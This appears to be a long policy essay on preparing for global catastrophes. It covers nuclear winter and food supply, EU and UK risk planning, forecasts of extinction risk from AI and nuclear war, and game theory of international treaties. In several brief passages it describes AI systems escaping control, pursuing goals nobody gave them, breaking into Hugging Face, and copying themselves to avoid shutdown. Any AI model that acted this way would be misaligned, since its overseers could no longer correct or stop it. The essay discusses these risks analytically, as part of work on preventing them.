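In a 2020 article in *Global Policy*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg sorted defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps it from killing everyone. The risk that remains is a product:

chance of extinction = chance that it starts × chance that it then spreads worldwide × chance that it then kills everyone

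If these chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, the combined chance is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the combined chance, so a government should work on whichever layer it can improve most cheaply.

| Risk | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Arms control, hotlines | A ceasefire after the first strikes | Food that does not depend on normal harvests |
| Climate change | Cutting emissions | Aid after failed harvests, before hunger leads to conflict | Hardier crops, resettlement |
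| Loss of control of AI | Testing and security before release | Cutting escaped systems off from computers and money | Power and water systems that people can run by hand |

### Which hazards can escalate worldwide

Nobody can prepare equally for everything, so it helps to know which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) screened for such hazards in a catalogue of 302, ranging from pesticides to meteorites, compiled by the UN's disaster agency and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world. They reviewed the research on catastrophic risk, held two expert consultations and surveyed specialists in each type of hazard, using 254 responses.

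For each hazard they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought so. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, an agreement of 49%. Stauffer and colleagues left out hazards with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
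- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue had no entry for climate change or AI. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as drivers that can create other hazards or make them worse.

The list is more useful for identifying hazards that governments should examine than for deciding which are most dangerous. It measures how far specialists agreed, not how likely or deadly each hazard is, so it includes both algal blooms and nuclear winter. Some entries may also rest on only a few answers. But the screening did expose a serious gap in the official catalogue, because governments that relied on it would have missed AI.

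### What the EU prepares for

The EU's main plan is the *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), written by the European Commission and the High Representative. Its 30 key actions include regular EU-wide exercises and common stockpiles of medicines, energy equipment and possibly food. The Commission admits that EU crisis management has been mostly reactive, and that nobody had assessed all the risks together, including their knock-on effects. It planned to produce such an assessment in 2026.

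The action that most affects ordinary people is a target for every household to be able to cope without outside help for 72 hours. The Commission has since published non-binding guidelines on this and plans to hold the first EU Preparedness Day in October 2027, according to the Greek news site MyPortal.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, did much of the groundwork. It analysed 47 natural, technological, social and geopolitical risks and reviewed 38 reports by EU institutions. Geopolitical instability was the driver that affected the most risks, ahead of weak governance and climate change, according to PEER's *How can we prepare to face the risks of today*. The Centre wants the EU to plan for rare events, such as solar storms and nuclear incidents, and for climate tipping points. The world could pass at least five tipping points if warming exceeds 1.5°C.

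In the Joint Research Centre's 2024 foresight study, *Risks on the horizon*, experts judged three of 40 risks to be potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". The last sounds much like loss of control of AI, but the Commission's strategy a year later did not list AI as a threat.

When a disaster strikes, the affected country can ask for help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism's coordination centre in Brussels, and other countries offer what they can spare. In the summer of 2026, a Czech helicopter helped to fight wildfires near Bordeaux. Governments have used the mechanism more than 900 times, for emergencies in about 160 countries (Centrum.cz's *Požáry, pandemie, válka. Unie chce být lépe připravená na všechny typy krizí*). If national resources run out, the EU can send equipment from a shared reserve called rescEU.

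| | Nuclear war | Climate extremes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Union Strategy | Covers armed attack and nuclear or radiological threats, without planning for nuclear war | Covered in detail, with a climate adaptation plan | Not listed as a threat |
| Analysis of 47 risks | Recommends more planning for nuclear incidents | Covered, including tipping points | Counts technological development among the drivers of other risks |
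| Civil Protection Mechanism and rescEU | Some medical and decontamination supplies | Main use: firefighting aircraft, flood relief, shelters | Nothing specific, though generators would help after an attack on the power grid |

The mechanism works because disasters usually strike only a few places at a time. Czechia could lend its helicopter because its own forests were not burning. After a large nuclear war, every member state would lose its harvest in the same year, so none would have food to spare. The 72-hour target is similarly limited, because it helps people hold out until the emergency services reach them, and a nuclear winter would last for years.

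The funding is also scaled to ordinary disasters. In November 2026 the European Parliament asked for €12.42 billion for civil protection and health emergencies from 2028 to 2034, compared with the €10.68 billion the Commission had proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises*. Even the higher figure is about €4 a year for each EU resident. Some politicians would also resist a larger role for the EU, since they already object to it taking over more national powers.

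The Commission has asked preparEU, a group of 17 firefighters, crisis managers and academics, to review Europe's capacities and report by spring 2027. The review includes storms, wildfires, technological risks and the failure of critical infrastructure (Sfrijan 2026, *Europa se pregătește pentru crize majore*). The Joint Research Centre has suggested planning by capability instead of by hazard, with the continuity of essential services as the top priority for 2040 (The Brussels Times, *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems*). This approach would suit AI well, because officials can plan how to run a waterworks without computers before they agree on how the computers might fail.

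### Britain's register and America's assessment

Britain publishes a National Risk Register, a shortened version of a secret assessment. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, including a nuclear exchange between other countries. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. Officials look two years ahead for attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural disasters. A government department leads the preparation for each risk. The government analyses climate change and AI separately as "chronic" risks, which build up over time.

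The United States looked further ahead in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the December 2022 law that defined existential risk. Congress asked for estimates covering the next 30 years. In the resulting assessment, RAND researchers found that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI were growing, while those from asteroids and supervolcanoes were not. The law also required officials to plan how they would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and to test the plan in an exercise.

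British officials revise their register every few years and know which department is responsible for each risk, but the register covers only five years, which is too short a period for the rarest disasters. The American law covers those disasters but requires a new assessment only once a decade. RAND published its report in October 2024, nearly two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An update in the 2030s would be far too late to guide AI policy.

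### Feeding people without sunlight

A sudden loss of sunlight is one of the few global catastrophes for which a government could work through the whole cycle today. Soot from a nuclear war could block sunlight, and gases from a very large volcanic eruption could form a haze that reflects it. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century. They cite estimates that such an eruption could leave 1 billion to 2.9 billion people short of food. Almost everyone is exposed, but people in poor countries that import their grain are the most vulnerable.

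Choosing measures starts with knowing which crops the world grows and how they are used. In a 2013 study in *Environmental Research Letters*, Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated that of every 100 calories in the world's crops, people eat 55 directly, animals eat 36, and 9 go to fuel and other industrial uses. The animals return only about 4 calories as meat, milk and eggs. People therefore get about 59 of the 100 calories, and could get many more by eating the maize and soya now fed to animals.

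Grain stores hold roughly 30% of a year's use, or about 20 calories on the same scale. The table shows roughly how far crops and stores would go toward feeding people.

| Fall in harvest | Share of normal diet if crops go to the same uses | Share if people eat all the crops | How long stores would fill the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Over 100% | No gap |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | About two years |
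| 90% | 10% | 17% | About five months |

If harvests fell by half, redirecting animal feed to people would help more than any other measure. It would fall far short after a full-scale war between Russia and the United States, which Xia and colleagues estimated would cut crop calories by about 90% within three or four years. People would then need foods that grow in cold and dim light. Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues estimated in *Earth's Future* in 2024 that seaweed farms in tropical seas could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, though people could eat only part of it because seaweed contains so much iodine. If food stores ran out after five months, millions could starve while the farms were still expanding. Early rationing, less waste and meat from slaughtered herds would have to cover those months.

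Who gets the food depends on trade. Suppose two equally large countries are left with 120% and 60% of the food they need. If they share, both have 90%, which means hunger but probably not mass starvation. If the first bans exports, it keeps a surplus while people in the second die. Governments have often imposed such bans in much milder shortages, as India did with wheat in 2022. About half of the world's stored grain is in China, so Egypt could run short even if the global average in the table looked adequate.

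No agriculture ministry could manage the plan alone, because it would also involve ports, fisheries, fuel and the police. The prime minister's office or its equivalent is best placed to lead it. An exercise could present ministers with a harvest half the normal size and give them a day to decide whether to slaughter the herds and whether to honour export contracts. Afterwards, officials would update the plan as stocks changed and as scientists learned more about how much soot a burning city produces. Finland already stores at least six months' supply of grain, though mainly in case of war or blocked sea routes.

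### Short horizons and misleading matrices

Few governments have planned for a loss of sunlight in this way, partly because officials look only a few years ahead. A risk of one in six per century gives, over five years,

1 − (5/6)^(5/100) ≈ 0.9%

That is the second-lowest likelihood score on Britain's scale. A minister who expects to be in office for three years has even less reason to spend money on it, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster.

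The risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, can hide the worst dangers. *Global Risks to the EU* (Anghel, 2025) reports a survey in which 395 experts scored 30 conflict-related risks for 2025. They gave Russian use of nuclear weapons the highest impact and the lowest likelihood, which placed it in the "moderate" category along with the collapse of the Lebanese state. Anghel points out that the impact would still be extremely high, which a minister who reads only the label may miss.

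Scales that stop too early cause a further problem. In Britain, anything that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people scores the same 5 as one that kills 20 million. Many organisations multiply this score by a score for likelihood. If the smaller disaster has a 20% chance of happening and the larger a 0.5% chance, the results are 4 × 5 = 20 and 2 × 5 = 10. The matrix therefore ranks the smaller disaster higher, although its expected deaths are 400 and the larger one's are 100,000.

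Risk managers can fix much of this without giving up the method. They can add higher steps to the impact scale, look 30 years ahead as Congress did, and keep a separate list of disasters so large that governments should plan for them however unlikely they are. Stauffer and colleagues recommend ranking hazards by how far they could escalate rather than how often they occur. Better scores would not fix political incentives, so a legal duty to assess risks and hold emergency exercises, like the American one, is worth having.

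### Preparing for events that could kill everyone

Good preparation can save many lives. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country then built shelters and a network of volunteers who spread warnings, and when Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, it killed a few dozen people there. But Bangladesh could learn from one storm to the next and outside help could reach the survivors, neither of which would be possible in a catastrophe that threatened everyone.

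Preparation could do harm if it made leaders less afraid of war. In the early 1980s an American defence official, T. K. Jones, suggested that most people could survive a nuclear war if they had enough shovels to dig shelters. Remarks like this alarmed people who thought that fear of nuclear war prevented it. Food reserves seem unlikely to reduce that fear, because they would not save the cities of a country that started a war.

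A harder objection is that a hostile AI system that had taken control could go on acting against the survivors, whereas soot eventually falls out of the sky. If such a system would kill everyone in 95% of cases, and an expensive network of refuges cut this to 90%, the chance of extinction would fall by only about a twentieth. The money would be better spent on stopping such a system while people can still switch it off.

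Most AI disasters would be much less severe than that, and risk managers can help more with those. The Commission could use its promised EU-wide exercises to simulate an attack by AI agents on the power grids of several countries at once, and find out which hospitals and waterworks could keep running without their computers.

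## Can estimates of extinction risk guide policy?

Risk managers can estimate the likelihood of a flood from past records, but human extinction has no precedent. Researchers therefore survey experts, hold forecasting tournaments, build physical models and extrapolate from disasters that nearly happened. Their estimates differ so widely that two governments ranking dangers by likelihood and impact could reach opposite priorities.

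Surveys are the cheapest way to estimate extinction risk. In January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents how likely this outcome was to result from humans losing control of AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers.

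Extrapolating from near misses looks more objective. According to Common Dreams, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* found records of 21 close calls with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years.

yearly chance of war = close calls per year × chance that a close call leads to war

The chance of at least one nuclear war by 2100 is about 22% if one close call in 100 leads to war, and 2.4% if one in 1,000 does. The record does not show which fraction is closer to the truth. None of the 21 recorded close calls led to war, so it is unlikely that more than about 13% of such incidents do, but any lower figure is possible.

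### The Lancet Commission

The same panel, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, tried to measure extinction risks and ordinary health problems on one scale. It presented its report at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, co-chaired the commission. Its 35 members work in health, economics, security, governance and technology, according to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026).

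The Commission counts disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 of them, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health loses two. COVID-19 cost the world about 500 million. For each threat, the Commission modelled a better and a worse future up to 2100 and treated the gap as harm that policy could prevent:

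avoidable loss = healthy years lost in the worse future − healthy years lost in the better one

The Commission chose 17 threats from hundreds of candidates. According to the Greek site HealthStat, each had to be capable of causing the loss of at least a billion healthy years by 2100, have enough data to model, and be something governments could act on. Seven are familiar health concerns: obesity, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition and unhealthy ageing. Another eight are antimicrobial resistance, natural pandemics, air pollution, climate change, conventional war, low education, income inequality and cuts in health aid. The Commission attributes "extinction potential" this century only to the last two, malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine.

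| Threat | Healthy years that action could save by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low education | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear war and famine | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The figures for AI and nuclear war take account of how unlikely these events are. Action against nuclear war would also prevent an estimated 133 million deaths, according to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026). The Commission warns against reading its numbers as a ranking. As Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, they also cannot be added up, because the same person may be poor, be obese and have little schooling. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely. It also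 left out "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any yet.

The label "malicious AI" is misleading because it covers more than people who use AI to design a pathogen. It also includes failures of AI in critical infrastructure and AI agents that escape control and pursue goals nobody gave them, and these may involve no malice. A health or interior minister cannot tell from a single figure of 10.4 billion how much would be saved by better security against terrorists and how much depends on how companies train their models.

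The climate figure compares outcomes at 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming, and mainly reflects causes such as heat and air pollution. Infobae reports that the Commission could not fully quantify droughts, water shortages, lost harvests or displacement. These effects are the most likely to turn warming into a global catastrophe, so the low figure is a poor guide to the worst cases.

### Where the AI probabilities come from

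The Commission had no past AI catastrophe to extrapolate from, so it relied on forecasts. It reports that "superforecasters" put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces both figures to a 2022 forecasting tournament.

Superforecasters are generalists who have predicted events such as elections and wars with unusual accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological risks and nine on climate change, while the other 15 studied extinction risks in general.

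Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, for dates from 2024 to 2100. They then joined teams of 16, saw one another's numbers and argued about them, with $1,000 prizes for the best comments. The organisers later mixed superforecasters with specialists. Each team wrote up its reasoning, read another team's account and could then revise its forecasts.

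A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that no more than 5,000 people survived. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
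| Nuclear extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but about one-fifth as likely to cause extinction. A government that trusted these estimates would therefore start with nuclear weapons if it wanted to prevent mass death, but with AI if it cared mainly about extinction.

The two groups also failed to persuade each other, although they had months to try and money to win. This weakens the hope that careful argument will produce a single usable number. Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that the groups did agree that nuclear war and AI were much bigger worries than anything else.

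The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Commission's AI probabilities were four years old when it published them. The institute has since checked some of the short-range forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems won gold in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

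The specialists could still be wrong about extinction, since the institute found no clear link between how well people forecast the near future and how much danger they expected from AI. But the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate looks out of date by their own reasoning, because they said in 2022 that they would more than quadruple it if human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that forecasters considered a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly.

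People inside AI companies sometimes give much higher estimates. Anderson reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. That is over three times what the tournament's specialists gave for the whole century. Hubinger knows the technology better than almost any superforecaster, but people who choose to work on preventing a disaster tend to have already thought it likely.

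### How much soot a nuclear war would produce

Scientists can at least model the harm a nuclear war would do, if not its likelihood. The best-known famine figures come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, who started with an amount of soot in the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to estimate the loss of sunlight, warmth and rain, and crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting loss of food. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped.

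| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without enough food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| US–Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Nearly everything depends on the soot, which is itself the product of several uncertain numbers:

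soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × soot per unit of fuel × share that reaches the stratosphere

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire after a single small explosion and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the planet much. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and several colleagues objected that the simulation used an American suburb, which has far less to burn than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. The Los Alamos team stood by its result. In 2020 a group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that how high the soot rose depended largely on how densely the fuel was packed.

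Real fires have not settled whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. The bombing of Hiroshima started a firestorm, which can carry smoke very high, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose to about 23 km, as nuclear-winter models had predicted. But that smoke contained only a small fraction of the soot that the models predict from even a limited nuclear war.

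The Commission's estimate of 133 million preventable deaths depends heavily on the disputed risk of nuclear winter. Lowering the chance of a war that kills five billion people by 2.7 percentage points would save about that many lives on average. If there were no nuclear winter and the same war killed 360 million, the same reduction would save fewer than 10 million. Preventing the war would be well worth the effort in either case. Whether soot would cause a nuclear winter matters more for government decisions about how much to spend on emergency food.

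Even the worst of these nuclear war scenarios leaves billions of people alive, and Australia and New Zealand could probably feed themselves. Extinction would require a further disaster, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Nuclear war is therefore more clearly a global catastrophic risk than an existential one.

### Whether climate change is existential

Climate scientists have a simple rule for how much the planet will eventually warm:

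warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(CO2 concentration ÷ 280)

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, whose pre-industrial concentration was 280 parts per million. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2–5°C. The concentration is now about 430 parts per million. If it reached 700, the best estimate of eventual warming would be 4.0°C, but the range would run from 2.6°C to 6.6°C. Such emissions could therefore cause extreme warming if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive.

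The 4.4°C of warming in the Commission's worse scenario matches the IPCC's best estimate for the end of the century with very high emissions. Most energy analysts now think such emissions are unlikely because clean power has become cheap. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C.

Tipping points could add to the damage at lower temperatures. In a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could begin an irreversible decline at around 1.5°C, though the melting would take centuries or millennia. For the Atlantic currents that keep northern Europe mild, their best estimate of the threshold was 4°C, but it could be as low as 1.4°C. A collapse of these currents could take only about 50 years. It would chill much of Europe and shift the tropical rains that hundreds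 of millions of farmers depend on.

None of this would kill everyone directly. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that at about 7°C of warming, some regions would at times become so hot and humid that no human body could cool itself. Such conditions would reach the places where most people now live at 11–12°C of warming. Atmospheric physicists also doubt that human greenhouse gas emissions could set off a runaway effect that boils away the oceans.

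In their 2022 article *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues expect the worst outcomes of climate change to come through famine, war and the breakdown of states, and argue that researchers have neglected warming above 3°C. Their case for more research is strong, because nobody can put a sensible probability on such chains of events today. But a chain that includes a nuclear war is also part of the nuclear risk, and counting it under both would exaggerate the total. "Global catastrophic" describes climate change better than "existential" for the world as a whole, though "existential" is accurate for Tuvalu, a nation of low islands that the sea may make uninhabitable.

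### When the choice of estimate changes the decision

With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 0.4% chance of extinction means about 33 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means 246 million. If each death loses 50 years of healthy life, the expected loss is 1.6 billion healthy years at the lower estimate and 12.3 billion at the higher. AI would therefore rank just below climate change in the Commission's table if the Commission accepted the lower forecast, and just below income inequality if it accepted the higher one.

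If governments will pay €3 million to prevent one death, roughly what European cost-benefit studies assume, removing the whole risk of extinction from AI would be worth about €98 trillion on the superforecasters' estimate of that risk and €738 trillion on the specialists'. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that cost €300 trillion over the century, in lost growth and medical advances, would therefore be justified only on the specialists' estimate.

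For cheaper measures, the choice of forecaster hardly matters. If a €1 billion testing programme reduced the risk by only a thousandth, it would save 33,000 lives on average by the lower estimate of 0.4%, at about €30,000 each. By the higher estimate of 3%, it would cost about €4,000 per life. Hospitals routinely spend more than either amount to save a life. But the thousandth is also a guess, and officials should probably worry more about it than about which estimate to use.

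All these sums count only people alive today, so anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about extinction will want to spend more than they suggest.

### The sceptics' case

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires in similar houses, but there is no set of similar civilisations from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Physicists can calculate an asteroid's path using established theory, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their scores may barely reflect even large errors about very unlikely events.

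In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others, who saw examples of very rare events and answered in the form "one in X", had a median of one in 15 million. Specialists' answers probably vary less, but the survey of AI researchers shows that wording affects them too.

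Multiplying such numbers can also mislead. Because extinction would kill everyone alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. A campaigner can therefore justify almost any expense by naming a disaster that nobody can rule out. A government that used this method without some check on the evidence would end up prioritising whichever danger had the most imaginative advocates.

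Other objections are political. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* complained that talk of an AI doomsday drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and wrongful arrests. Talk of existential risk may also tempt governments to claim emergency powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 that if some future technology let individuals destroy civilisation, constant surveillance of everyone might be the only protection. AI companies may also benefit from such warnings, which can make their products seem powerful. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, has accused large companies of stirring up fear of extinction to win regulation that would burden smaller competitors.

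The worry that existential risks from AI distract people from its present harms is the easiest to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The study does not cover ministers' budgets or researchers' careers, where money or time spent on one subject can leave less for another.

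Emergency powers are a more serious danger, but people who worry about existential risk have their own reason to oppose them, since a permanent worldwide tyranny is one of the outcomes they want to prevent. They have not always weighed that risk against the risk of extinction, but by their own standards, a surveillance system that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raised the risk of such a tyranny by two would do more harm than good.

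The EU's rules on systemic risk burden the companies that issue the warnings but spare most of their smaller rivals. Ng would be right to suspect a licence that only a rich company could afford. Some people also make sacrifices when they give warnings. According to Anderson, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

Even a government that dismisses estimates of extinction risk as guesswork cannot avoid guessing. A finance minister who gives flood barriers €5 billion and nuclear-winter food reserves nothing has judged nuclear winter too unlikely, or too hard to do anything about, to deserve money. Leaving the probability unstated makes that judgement harder for parliament or the public to challenge, and no better informed. But giving a single number can mislead as badly as giving none, so officials should publish the range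 of estimates, say who produced it, and show which decisions would change across it.

### Brussels in September 2026

EU officials took that month's warnings of extinction calmly. Their position, according to the headline of Soares' article, was that Europe's AI rules are enough. The Commission's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were about break-ins that had already happened and did not depend on any estimate of extinction risk.

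This calm is defensible for the existing duties, because testing models, securing them and reporting incidents cost little enough to be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%. The judgement that no more is needed is harder to defend, because it depends on how large the risk is, and the EU has never published its own estimate. The Commission could reasonably produce one, since companies are already expected to estimate the risks from their models under the Code of Practice.

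### What would narrow the disagreement

The dispute about soot is the one that ordinary research is most likely to resolve. Scientists could survey how much fuel real cities contain, burn samples of modern building materials and have rival teams model the same fire. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027. Three nuclear-armed states, France, Russia and Britain, voted against it.

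Researchers understand the physics of climate change well but know much less about how societies break down. More studies of how simultaneous harvest failures affect prices, migration and war would help more than a more precise estimate of climate sensitivity. The Commission wants to update its estimates regularly, and CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* mentions a yearly review. The Commission could start by replacing the 2022 forecasts for AI.

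New forecasts alone will probably not bring together people who worry about existential risk from AI and those who are sceptical of it. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 11 people from each group spent weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. The best they found was an independent evaluation of whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and they expected its result to close only about 5% of the gap.

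The sceptics and the worried group disagreed far less over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would change the world. Forecasters can collect evidence on those questions every year, which they can't do for extinction itself.

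## Do international agreements change what states do?

Governments that agree on how serious a danger is may still leave others to reduce it. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it, a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, such a treaty can achieve little more than they would have achieved without one.

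### Ten states and one danger

Suppose that each of ten identical states can cut its emissions at a cost of 4.5, and that every cut is worth 1 to each of the ten. A state that acts alone loses 3.5 (1 − 4.5), but if all ten act, each gains 5.5 (10 − 4.5). In a treaty with *s* members, each member gains *s* − 4.5, while an outsider gains *s* because it benefits from the members' cuts without making its own.

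| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

Only a treaty with five members is stable. If one of the five left, the other four would lose money by continuing and would give up too, so the deserter would lose its gain of 0.5. In a treaty of six, a member could raise its gain from 1.5 to 5 by leaving, because the other five would carry on. For the same reason, no outsider joins the five, and the ten states together get only half of what they could have had.

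McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, explain that the number of states in a stable agreement is the smallest whole number that is at least the cost of one state's emissions cut divided by the cut's benefit to each state. Perversely, more states join when full cooperation is worth less. For example, if there were ten states and each cut brought every state a benefit of 1, nine states would join at a cost of 8.5 per cut, but full cooperation would be worth only 15 to the whole group. At a cost of 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but only two states would join.

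In a model where members pay for inspectors, five members would lose money if inspection cost each of them 0.8, so the treaty needs a sixth. Costly inspection can therefore make a treaty larger, but if it costs too much, no treaty forms.

Side payments can bring the other five states into the treaty. If all ten joined, each would gain 5.5, but a state that then left would gain 9. The original five would therefore have to pay each of the others 3.5 to stay. That would still leave the original five with 2 each, four times what they had before. But each of them would prefer to be one of the states receiving payments, so the plan works only if they first make a binding commitment.

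Trade measures change the incentives more thoroughly. Suppose a state gains 1 from trading with each of the others, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. When six states have joined, a seventh would get −0.5 by joining and 0 by staying out. When seven have joined, an eighth would get 1.5 by joining and 0 by staying out. Once eight have joined, every state wants to be a member, but a smaller treaty would collapse. Negotiators can therefore write the treaty to take effect only once eight states have ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe turning free riding into a coordination problem as the best that linking trade to a shared danger can do.

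A trade ban also hurts the treaty members who impose it, so non-members may not believe the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or seem legitimate for climate change as a whole, and preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

### Promising what one would have done anyway

A state can comply fully with a treaty without changing its behaviour if the treaty requires only what the state would have done anyway. Researchers call this the selection problem. In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states obey most of their treaties without being threatened. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that governments comply so readily because, without enforcement, they write treaties that require little.

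Economists and political scientists have tried several ways around the problem. One is to compare how a state's behaviour changes after it joins an agreement with the change in similar states that stayed out. Another is to model which states are likely to join, then check whether members behave differently than the model predicts. A third is to find something that makes a state more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the behaviour being studied. None of these methods can fully measure what a government privately intended.

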